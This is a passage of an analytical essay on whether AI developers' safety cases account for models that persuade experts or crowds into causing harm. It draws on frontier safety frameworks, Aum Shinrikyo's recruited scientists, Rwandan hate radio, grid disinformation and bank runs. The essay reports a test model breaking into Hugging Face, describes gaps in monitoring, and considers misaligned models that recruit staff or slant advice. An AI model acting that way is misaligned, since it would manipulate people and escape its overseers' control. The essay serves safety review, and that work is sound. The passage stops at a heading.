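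On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It gave two reasons, neither of them about persuasion: one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and said that monitoring, alignment and containment should be strengthened.

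OpenAI's April 2025 text still seems to be in force, although OpenAI said there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices, and the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version of the April 2025 text.

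### Google's manipulation level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which Google DeepMind works under, gives persuasion its own threshold. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified. The change must also be one "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

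Google commits to assessing each new frontier model against its critical levels before the first external release. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers its risk acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This is an inability claim with a separate part for manipulation, which Google DeepMind has studied in experiments with human participants.

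The wording still leaves room for doubt, because "systematically" suggests a model that changes minds reliably, but a recruiter needs only occasional success. A reviewer should also ask which high-stakes contexts Google has identified, since a test on money or health decisions may be weak evidence of whether a model could persuade a scientist to join a plot. Google acknowledges that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially.

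The more important limit is that Google places the level under misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model's abilities to cause harm. The section on misalignment has a different threshold. It covers models that are stealthy enough to get around basic oversight and aware enough of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Neither that threshold nor the ones for automated AI research mention manipulation, so the framework has no clear place for a model that recruits people for its own ends.

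This affects what Google has to do, because for the misuse levels it requires deployment safeguards only before external release, not for internal use or further development. If a model reaches the manipulation level while only Google's staff can talk to it, the people it could persuade are engineers with access to valuable systems, possibly including the model's own weights. Google considers that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. But a background check done at hiring can't show whether an engineer is still trustworthy after a few months of conversation with the model. If the model has also reached the stealth threshold, Google will assess high-risk internal uses for misalignment, and a reviewer should check whether that assessment considers the model's influence on staff.

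Google recommends a fairly modest level of security for models with this ability, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Like OpenAI's similar reasoning, this is more convincing when the target is public opinion than when it is a single official who holds the right password.

### The EU code and Anthropic

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, also treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of its own. The code describes it as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This covers the politician whose AI adviser turns him against his staff, a case that OpenAI's examples leave out, but not an ordinary chemist, who is neither. Signatories are supposed to use model evaluations when they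 analyse each systemic risk, so a reviewer can fairly ask which evaluation of manipulation OpenAI ran before a release, whatever the company thinks about monitoring.

Anthropic acknowledged in a note in its October 2024 scaling policy that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but made no commitment about them because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. The reviewer should check whether any later version turns that note into a threshold. The reviewer should also search Anthropic's risk reports for more than the word "persuasion", because a misaligned model that slants its advice to an official is persuading that official even if Anthropic calls this sabotage.

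| Framework | Where persuasion stands | Misuse or misalignment | Test required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | Separate | Not limited to either | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Dropped, with social engineering folded into Long-range Autonomy | Misalignment, for the folded-in part | No separate test |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Separate in name, with no tiers | Mostly misuse | No, OpenAI prefers monitoring |
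| Google, version 3.1, 2026 | Separate, exploratory | Misuse | Yes, for new frontier models |
| EU code of practice | Separate | Not limited to either | Yes, as part of the risk analysis |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Acknowledged, with no threshold | Neither | No |

### Which technical inability claims still stand

The reduction argument can be used only where the other inability claims are true, as they mostly were in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that month that its models' limitations had given it confidence in their safety, and that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It also warned that this would soon change.

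In cybersecurity it has changed. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model has Critical ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a high-level goal. In its September system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) calls the model its first to reach that level.

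A second model has since received the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, and that it had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. So OpenAI can't use the reduction argument for hacking with either model.

It has to rely on safeguards, which may not check for persuasion. Constantin describes new monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its strongest models and, since 7 August, whenever Astra uses tools, but a conversation that persuades a chemist need not involve tools. The monitoring was also not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist said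 this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The break-in also makes it hard to claim that OpenAI's strongest models cannot act on their own.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past its first chemical and biological threshold, which covers help with known weapons, but not its second, which covers novel ones. So Anthropic can't use the reduction argument for a known nerve agent, but it can still cite an inability claim for a new pathogen.

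Even if a developer's model is below every chemical and biological threshold, those thresholds may not cover the people it could persuade. OpenAI's High level concerns novices making known weapons, and most of its Critical level concerns experts developing new ones. The persuaded chemist is an expert making a known weapon, and so fits neither description.

OpenAI bases its claim about nuclear weapons on the need for classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. That claim still stands, but it depends more on physical and legal barriers than on any test of a model.

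Developers of weaker models may still be able to make all of these inability claims. They should date the results that support the claims, and test again when they improve a model or allow users to fine-tune it. In less than a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a Critical cyber rating to releasing a model with that rating.

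## Checking whether persuaded experts supply the missing skill

An inability claim for chemistry would cover recruited experts if a recruiter without technical skill could not get it from the people he recruits. In at least one well-documented historical case, a recruiter did get the skill he lacked from his recruits.

The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had no scientific training. The fullest account of the sect's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Washington think tank CNAS. The team interviewed former members in Tokyo, several of them under sentence of death. Each prison interview could last at most an hour, the prison allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to take part. Even so, the interviews were a big improvement on earlier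 accounts. Danzig and colleagues quote John Parachini, who wrote the Aum chapter in RAND's 2005 case studies of how terrorist groups learn, as saying that accounts of the biological work relied heavily on press reports and court testimony.

### How Asahara found his scientists

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up in a poor family, blind in one eye and with little sight in the other. He worked as an acupuncturist and masseur, failed to get into university, and opened a clinic and a herbal pharmacy. In 1982 he was briefly in jail for breaking drug laws. Two years later he started a yoga studio in Tokyo, and in 1985 a magazine about the paranormal printed a photograph in which he seemed to float. People who wanted the same experience came to him.

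Aum Shinrikyo had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989, of whom 390 had given up their homes and property to live as monks and nuns. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995.

Many members came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Danzig and colleagues give short biographies of six leaders who were closely involved in the weapons programmes:

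| Leader | Training | How he came to Aum | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics degree, research job at a steel company | Read its publications, joined in 1987 | Directed the weapons work |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Master's in telecommunications, a month at the space agency | Read the paranormal magazine, attended a seminar in 1986 | Spokesman |
| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Graduate study in landscape planning, job at a construction firm | Read Asahara's book in 1986 | Purchasing |
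| Seiichi Endo | Degree from an agricultural and veterinary university, graduate research on viruses | Joined in 1987 | Ran the biological programme |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medical degree | Wanted to understand his own trance-like states, joined in 1988 | Asahara's doctor, helped with both programmes |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's in chemistry | Went to a session with a friend in 1989 | Made the sarin |

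None of the six seems to have joined to hurt anyone. Unlike many terrorist groups, Aum did not advertise violence or look for violent recruits, and in 1986 Asahara was still preaching against killing. Several of the men wanted an explanation for strange experiences, and most or all of the male leaders had loved science fiction since childhood.

Tsuchiya's case is direct evidence against the willingness premise. He was already a trained chemist when Asahara brought him into a group that later asked him for a nerve agent.

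### From a hidden death to a nerve agent

Aum's first crime was covering up a death. In September 1988, while Aum was applying for legal status as a religion, a follower accidentally drowned during training. Asahara asked the people around him what to do and made clear that he wanted to keep the death quiet. No one objected, and they burned the body. When a friend of the dead man tried to leave the sect a few months later, Asahara had five of his men strangle him.

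In November 1989 a group of leaders murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, and his wife and one-year-old son. Nakagawa had been a monk for only three months, and Danzig and colleagues think the others included him because of his medical training. He became depressed after the murders, so Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that the month had built up his trust in Asahara. When they asked if any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

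Asahara and his closest followers stood for parliament in February 1990, and he received only 1,783 votes. He then ordered Endo and others to start a biological weapons programme.

The chemical programme began later, and deception may have mattered more in it than any argument for killing. Tsuchiya says Murai told him in June 1993 that Aum was under threat of chemical attack and asked him to find out how to identify the agents an enemy might use. Tsuchiya made a small amount of sarin, supposedly for testing and defence, and says he did not connect the project with anything illegal. Murai then asked for about 70 tons. Tsuchiya says he was reluctant, but he carried on. He claims he did not know how the sect would use what he made.

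If this is true, a false story was enough to get Tsuchiya to make the nerve agent the first time, and no one had to persuade him to become a murderer beforehand. He had an obvious motive to tell it this way. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge that all their informants had reason to say they had only followed orders, but found that the informants often accepted responsibility for what they had done.

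Aum had plenty of money. It spent about $7 million on the election and kept operating. The United Nations later estimated that its chemical plant and contents cost $30 million, and about 100 members worked on the project. Bleek adds that Aum controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. However, the plant never produced sarin, and the sarin Aum used came from laboratories.

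That was enough to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The official count of injured in Tokyo is above 6,000, but most of those are people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred had serious physical injuries. The biological programme made dozens of releases between 1990 and 1995 and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody.

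### Why one programme killed and the other did not

The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, funding source and chaotic management, so the difference in their results is some evidence of how much recruits' skills matter. That difference was partly due to luck in who was recruited. Tsuchiya was an exceptionally able chemist, while Endo had studied viruses and was trying to work with bacteria.

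Danzig and colleagues think the more important reason is general. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can get from books and papers, from tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. A trained chemist could learn most of what he needed by reading. They suggest that growing microorganisms is more like playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which a person can learn only partly by reading. At the study's launch, Danzig said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (reported in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

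Bleek goes further and considers the biological failure overdetermined. He thinks the sect probably never had a dangerous organism, and that if it had found one, it would probably have failed at several later steps. He also warns against generalising from a single case, especially one this strange.

The way Aum chose its experts made things worse. Because it had to keep its work secret, it couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a government could, and it usually gave each job to the closest match among followers it already trusted. Endo owed his high rank mostly to his religious standing and his success at raising money, and his rank protected a programme that kept failing. Tsuchiya had a low rank, and people who knew less chemistry overruled him. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, an article on the sect as an engineering organisation, similarly attributes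 the failure of the sect's more complex projects to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership.

A leader who lacks skill can recruit people who have it, but willing people with degrees may still fail if they have never done the practical work. The ability to recruit counts against the reduction argument, while the need for practical experience supports it, more strongly for biology than for chemistry. Laboratory trials can measure how much of the practical gap an AI model could close.

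The Aum case also suggests that a model's technical weakness might limit what it could achieve through experts. Asahara couldn't judge his scientists' work. When the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment, and nobody in the sect could give an independent opinion. A model that knew little biology might be just as easy to fool. But a model could read a great many CVs, and it wouldn't need any knowledge of weapons to see from one that someone has worked with viruses and not bacteria. A developer who wants to rely on this limit should test whether the model can choose between experts and spot a bad excuse.

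Defenders of the reduction argument can also fairly point out that Aum's attacks were too small to be a catastrophe in Clymer and colleagues' sense. After years of work, the sect killed about twenty people with sarin. If recruited experts can do no more than that, they may not matter to a safety case that only covers catastrophes. But they probably can do more. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the Tokyo attack would have been deadlier if the sect hadn't destroyed its better sarin a few months earlier, when it feared a police raid. It is hard to know how much deadlier, and I wouldn't base a safety case on a guess either way.

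### Other groups that looked for experts

The Islamic State held territory and could recruit openly, so it did not have Aum's problem of secrecy. According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, it advertised jobs for scientists and technical experts and attracted people from countries such as the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. It assigned hundreds of people to the chemical programme. Its department for making all kinds of weapons and ammunition had a budget of more than $1 million a month.

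UNITAD, the UN team investigating the group's crimes in Iraq, found that the group also occupied the University of Mosul in June 2014 and that its experts used the laboratories and equipment there. The team's head told the Security Council that new experts had made the programme more varied and sophisticated, and that the team had identified more than 3,000 victims, a figure that is not a death toll (UN News' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq*). The Arms Control Association reports that the investigators' preliminary findings confirmed repeated chemical attacks on civilians between 2014 and 2016.

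This fits Danzig and colleagues' expectation that terrorists backed by a government would be much more dangerous because governments can bring in outside specialists. The Mosul case is weaker evidence about persuasion. We don't know how many of the experts believed in the cause, how many wanted the salary and how many were afraid to refuse. All three would count as persuasion in a safety case, but a chatbot lacks the power over experts that comes from controlling a city.

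Al-Qaeda had less success. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes its biological work in Afghanistan as a mildly serious effort that was poorly carried out and produced nothing. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists offered their services and advised Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second in command, but nuclear scientists are even less suited to biological work than a virologist is. The group also found people closer to the field. One was Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biological sciences, who spent several months trying to grow anthrax for the group, according to the 9/11 Commission. His degree and several months of work were not enough, which is consistent with what happened to Endo.

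The Rajneeshees, a religious sect in Oregon, show how much the required skill depends on the aim. In 1984 they contaminated restaurants with a common cause of food poisoning and made 751 people ill, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They stopped once they saw that the plan would not change the result. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) distinguishes attacks like this one, which use ordinary harmful materials, from attacks with agents that armies have selected for war. The second kind faces many more obstacles, and Zanders criticises analysts for assuming that a group that wants such a weapon will get it. The sect didn't need a scientist of Tsuchiya's ability, but food poisoning is also much less severe than the catastrophes that safety cases are about.

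### How many followers a recruiter needs

Asahara did not set out to find a chemist. He built a large following, and it turned out to contain one. Suppose that a share q of followers have a skill that the leader needs, and that each follower is an independent draw. The chance that a group of m followers includes at least one person with the skill is

1 − (1 − q)^m

because (1 − q)^m is the chance that all m of them lack it. If one follower in 1,000 has the skill (q = 0.001) and there are 1,000 followers, the chance is 63%. With 3,000 followers it is 95%, and with the 4,000 that Aum had in 1989 it is 98%.

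A plot that needs several skills is harder to staff. If it needs five, each as rare as this and independent of the others, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including all five, and a group of 4,000 has about a 91% chance. A large following is therefore a bigger advantage when the plot needs more skills.

The formula is useful for showing that a rare skill comes within reach as a group gets larger. I wouldn't trust the percentages, though, because the formula assumes independence, which is a poor assumption here and can make them too high or too low.

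People tend to join through friends, colleagues and courses, so their skills come in clusters. If the 1,000 followers are 100 groups of ten friends, and everyone in each group studied the same subject, there are only 100 independent chances that a follower has the skill. The probability that at least one does then drops from 63% to about 10%.

Targeting has the opposite effect, because a recruiter who lectures at universities, as Asahara did, meets far more scientists than one who preaches in the street. If q rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, he needs about 300 followers instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of recruiting someone with the skill. Aum's inner circle was far from a random group. Bleek counts roughly a dozen members who personally carried out crimes. A dozen random people would have about a 1% chance of including someone with any particular one-in-1,000 skill, but Aum's leaders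 included a physicist, a virologist, a doctor and a chemist.

Scientists and engineers may also be more or less likely than other people to join. The social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among violent Islamists with degrees than chance would predict. They argued that this was mainly due to blocked careers combined with a certain mindset, not to groups seeking out technical skill. If they are right, a movement can have a high q without trying. They did not find the same excess of engineers on the violent left, so the effect depends on the ideology.

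The formula also counts everyone who has a skill, but only those who would use it to kill matter. If only one skilled follower in twenty would agree, the relevant share in the first example falls from 0.001 to 0.00005, and the chance that a group of 1,000 includes a willing expert is about 5%. Followers' decisions to agree aren't independent either. It was much harder for any member of Aum to refuse once the people around him had taken part in a murder.

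### How far a model resembles Asahara

The same formula applies to a model that contacts experts directly, with m as the number of experts it talks to and q as the chance that any given expert agrees. If one chemist in 10,000 would agree, a model that talks to 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If one in a million would, the chance is 1%. The answer depends almost entirely on q, which nobody has measured.

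Aum is a poor guide to whether an AI model could persuade experts to help, because so much of what Asahara did was physical. His recruits lived in his compounds, cut off from their families. Followers put pressure on one another, went without sleep and knew that the sect might kill them if they tried to leave. Nakagawa remembered that when another of the Sakamoto killers was in distress, Asahara held him. A model can't do any of this by itself. The process was also slow, with more than four years between Tsuchiya's first session and the first time he made sarin.

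But the recruitment often began with something to read. Murai read the sect's publications, Hayakawa read a book and Joyu read a magazine, and all three later gave up their careers. A model can at least supply the reading, and unlike a book it can answer questions and adapt to the reader. The case does not show whether text alone could take a scientist from an interest in yoga to making a nerve agent. Tsuchiya's story suggests that a model might not have to persuade an expert to accept killing if the expert believes the work is defensive. That deception has limits, because an independent chemist could ask a colleague or look up the supposed client, whereas Tsuchiya lived inside the organisation that was misleading him.

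Famous cases also can't tell us how often attempts to recruit experts succeed. We know about Aum because it killed people. A leader who asked ten chemists for help and was refused by all of them would probably leave no trace, unless one of them called the police. The historical record therefore includes some successes and almost none of the failures. A few failures are recorded. For example, Joyu tried to recruit Russian engineers with experience of making sarin but failed, even though Aum had money and contacts in Russia.

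Most experts would presumably refuse to help. Zanders found in 1999 that terrorist groups had on the whole shown little interest in chemical and biological materials, and he knew of no organisation except Aum that had tried to acquire and use warfare agents on a large scale. This is reasonable evidence that the danger is small, but because Aum is a counterexample, it does not show that tests of a model's own chemistry skills cover recruited experts.

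### What a reviewer should ask

The developer should first establish which experts the model can reach, which depends on the product. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will reach many working chemists. A research assistant sold to pharmaceutical laboratories has fewer users, but a large share of them have the skills whose absence the safety case relies on. A model that can send email can also approach people who have never used it. The developer should be able to give a rough estimate of how many reachable people have each dangerous skill. The estimate should separate people who have a relevant degree from people who have done the practical work, because Endo's case shows that it would be a mistake to count every biologist as a potential weapon-maker.

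The reviewer should then look for where the developer assumes that none of these people is willing. The assumption may be unstated, but if every test participant is a novice, or the risk estimate uses a fixed number of attempts, the developer has probably left out willing experts. The reviewer should also ask what would change if one expert were willing. If a single willing chemist could cause the harm with no technical help from the model, the developer has to show either that the model can't reach such people or that it can't persuade them.

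"Willing" may also need to include experts who don't intend to kill anyone. A developer may have good reason to think that almost no chemist would knowingly make a nerve agent for a chatbot, but that reason would not cover a chemist who thinks she is helping to defend people against nerve agents, as Tsuchiya says he thought.

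## Checking for harms that many people can do without special skill

Some harms do not need an expert like Tsuchiya, because each person does something almost anyone can do and the damage comes from how many people do it. Tests of a model's chemistry or hacking skills are irrelevant to these harms. Everyone involved already has the means, so the reduction argument depends entirely on its willingness premise, that the model does not change how many people are prepared to act.

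These harms fall into three kinds:

- **Violence with simple weapons.** Many people attack their neighbours with whatever they have at home.
- **Overload.** Many people do something harmless at the same time, such as charging a car or withdrawing savings, and a system they share cannot cope.
- **Withholding.** Many people stop doing something that other people's safety depends on, such as getting vaccinated.

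### Radio and the killing in Rwanda

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died before a rebel army ended the genocide in July. Militias did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in, mainly with machetes and clubs. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsis and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers.

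The country's hills make it possible to estimate how much the broadcasts mattered. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM from its two transmitters. The station's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading. He therefore compared villages within the same commune (a local district) and adjusted for distance from the transmitter and each village's own terrain. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter, which should have nothing to do with how people there felt about Tutsis.

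Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. Villages with full reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, so the nationwide effect was smaller. He attributes 9.9% of all participation, or about 51,000 people, to the station. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence.

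Most of the effect on militias, 22 of the 29 percentage points, came from broadcasts reaching nearby villages. When more people within ten kilometres of a village could hear RTLM, more of its residents joined the militias, even if the village itself had no signal. The state station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much less extreme material and had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

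### Challenges to the radio estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that commentators exaggerate the role of radio. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most had joined after being asked in person, usually by an official, a local leader or a group of violent men. Straus concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional effects", such as encouraging some of the most extreme men and showing who held power. He repeated this view in a later version of his work, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

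The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A man who joined because a militia leader came to his door would truthfully tell Straus that radio had not led him to take part. But if the leader came because of the broadcasts, Yanagizawa-Drott's method would count the man's participation as an effect of them.

Straus also doubts that RTLM reached much of the country. He relies partly on trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. In the government data that Yanagizawa-Drott used, it was a 1,000-watt transmitter. Even on those data, only about a fifth of the population had reception, so Straus is right that most people could not hear the station at home. His point about timing is harder to assess. The most inflammatory recordings date from after mid-May, when most of the killing was over, but few from April survive.

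Danning (2018) makes the most direct criticism in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, written while he worked for an American free-speech organisation. He argues that reception is a poor measure of listening, because people in the region carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. He also tested whether a village's reception helps predict its prosecutions. Given two random villages, the full model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a model without the radio data. He also cites a 2017 analysis by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that found no link between reception and killing at the commune level.

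These are good reasons to distrust the precise figure of 10%, but they do not show that the effect was zero. If people in villages without a signal listened elsewhere, the comparison between villages would tend to understate the effect of the broadcasts. A factor that explains a tenth of the violence may also add little to a prediction when so much else varies between villages. The analysis of whole communes discards the differences between neighbouring villages, which Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on.

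### How much the broadcasts depended on the state

The perpetrators already had weapons, and the militias had organised down to village level with state support. Many perpetrators were motivated by the chance to loot their victims' property. Others were afraid, because militias and soldiers killed Hutus who opposed the genocide. RTLM did not have to make its listeners hate anyone if it could convince them that killing was safe and refusing was dangerous. *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, argues that even a sound estimate of the radio's effect cannot disprove Straus's view that such messages matter only amid wider violence.

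The harm was catastrophic. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative, but a tenth as many deaths would still be a catastrophe in Clymer and colleagues' sense.

German evidence also suggests that the effect of a medium depends on who controls it and who is listening. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that when the democratic government of the Weimar Republic broadcast its own political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with radio access. The effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive election, when the radio had become pro-Nazi. As Danning summarises their later results, anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities where anti-Semitism was historically strong, but backfired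 where it was historically weak. Denouncing a neighbour takes no skill, but it is dangerous only if the authorities act on it.

A developer can fairly argue that a chatbot has no state behind it, so it cannot promise anyone impunity or send a militia to the door of someone who refuses. This is a strong argument that a misaligned model could not start a genocide alone, but a much weaker one if a government or an armed movement uses the model, because the user then supplies what the model lacks. In either case, the argument depends on who uses the model and where, so the developer has to say which countries and users it has in mind and check again when those change.

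### Overloading the electricity grid

A shared system fails when the extra demand on it exceeds its spare capacity. If a message reaches m people, a share p of them act on it, and each adds an amount x to the load, the system fails when

m × p × x > spare capacity

Suppose a power line serves 1,000 similar homes and can carry 10% more than its normal peak. Every home gets a message, and each one that complies doubles its use at the peak. The line holds if 90 homes comply but fails if 110 do. A small gain in persuasiveness can therefore make no difference or cut off all 1,000 homes, depending on how close the line already is to its limit.

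*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who sends London households a fake offer of cheaper electricity in the evening, when demand is already highest. People who believe the offer charge their electric cars and run their appliances at the same time. The attacker needs no access to the grid's equipment or software.

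To estimate how many people would comply, Raman and colleagues recruited 5,124 people online and showed them a message offering half-price electricity from 8pm to 10pm. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message. Because people often overstate what they would do, the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities in three ways. In the most cautious version, a rating of 5 became a 12.5% chance of acting. They then simulated the message spreading through social networks of a million people, with each recipient forwarding it to at most three friends. Between 3.2% and 26.8% of the simulated population complied, depending on the assumptions and on how many people the attacker contacted first.

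The second part simulated London's distribution grid. The real layout is not public, so the simulation used an assumed layout in which power lines follow roads. In the main scenario, any line carrying more than 10% above its normal peak shut off, along with everything it supplied. If 15% of residents owned electric cars and the attacker first contacted 30% of the population, the blackout affected between 5.6% and 100% of residents.

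That range is wide partly because the result depends heavily on spare capacity. With electric-car ownership at 20% and 17% of people complying, 35.4% of consumers lost power when lines could carry an extra 10%. The figure fell to 5.9% with a 15% margin and 1.4% with a 20% margin. On a grid with plenty of spare capacity, the attack would be little more than a nuisance. The simulation left out commercial buildings and any response by the utility, and nobody has tested the message on real customers.

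The attack requires very little persuasion, because the people who comply want cheaper electricity and do not know they are doing harm. It would probably not be catastrophic. Raman and colleagues cite a *Guardian* report that put the cost to New York of the August 2003 blackout at $36 million an hour. At that rate, a blackout would have to last about 28 hours to cost $1 billion, which is still far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. A long blackout in extreme weather could kill many people, but the simulation does not estimate how long the power would stay off.

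A developer can also point out that a bulk text message would work without AI, so a model that writes a slightly better message may add little uplift. However, a widely used assistant could produce the same effect without an attacker. If millions of people let it decide when to charge their cars and it picks the same time for all of them, it synchronises their demand. A test of how well the model argues would not detect this risk, because its users already trust it to choose.

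### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run is another kind of overload. Banks lend or invest most of what people deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was unsound because it had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and needed to raise money.

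According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on the Friday. Together, these sums are about four-fifths of the roughly $173 billion the bank held in deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning. By comparison, when Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion over ten days.

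The depositors who joined the run already had the money in the bank and a way to move it. Few of them had to act, because the deposits were so concentrated. The head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told Congress that the ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion. About 94% of deposits were above the insurance limit, so most of the money was at risk if its owners left it there.

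Persuasion is hard to separate from motive here. Venture capital firms advised the companies they had invested in to move their money, and customers passed the warnings on. But the warnings worked because the losses were real. A depositor who expects others to leave also has a good reason to leave first, even if she thinks the bank could otherwise survive, so a persuasive message only has to change what she expects others to do. The same message would have achieved much less at a bank whose customers were mostly insured.

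The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, which is enough for a catastrophe under Clymer and colleagues' definition but well short of OpenAI's. Much of that loss came from bonds that had already fallen in value before the run, so the messages can't be blamed for all of it. A run could also cost more than this one, which the government stopped from spreading by guaranteeing all the bank's deposits that weekend.

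### Leaving an ordinary act undone

Vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic is one of the better-measured cases of withholding. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) ran experiments with 18,725 participants to see how reading particular claims changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines, then combined the predictions with data on how many American users had seen each link.

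Posts that fact-checkers had marked as false lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unmarked posts that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The marked posts had a larger effect on each person who saw them, but far fewer people saw them. Some of the most widely seen stories came from mainstream news outlets and reported real deaths soon after vaccination, leaving readers to infer that the vaccine was to blame.

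An effect of 2.28 points across about 233 million users is equivalent to about 5.3 million people deciding against a vaccine. If all of them would otherwise have had it, and it would have lowered each person's risk of dying by one in 1,000, the posts would have caused about 5,300 deaths. Both assumptions are only for illustration, and people don't always act on their intentions, but the example shows how a tiny average effect can reach a catastrophic scale when the audience is large enough.

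People need no skill or resources to refuse a vaccine. Existing distrust of vaccines probably explains much more of the refusal than these posts do, and the harm also required a dangerous virus that was already spreading. The most useful finding for a developer is that the unmarked posts had a larger effect than the marked ones. A model could have the same effect by choosing which true stories to mention, and a test that counts its false statements would not detect this.

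Persuading people not to act can also make violence easier. Danning quotes Straus's 2015 argument that leaders planning a genocide do not need most people to take part, only "citizens not to mobilise to resist violence". A model that persuaded people to stay at home could help such leaders without recommending an attack. This effect is harder to measure than an effect on vaccination, because nobody records protests that did not happen.

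### Whether mass harms are slow enough to stop

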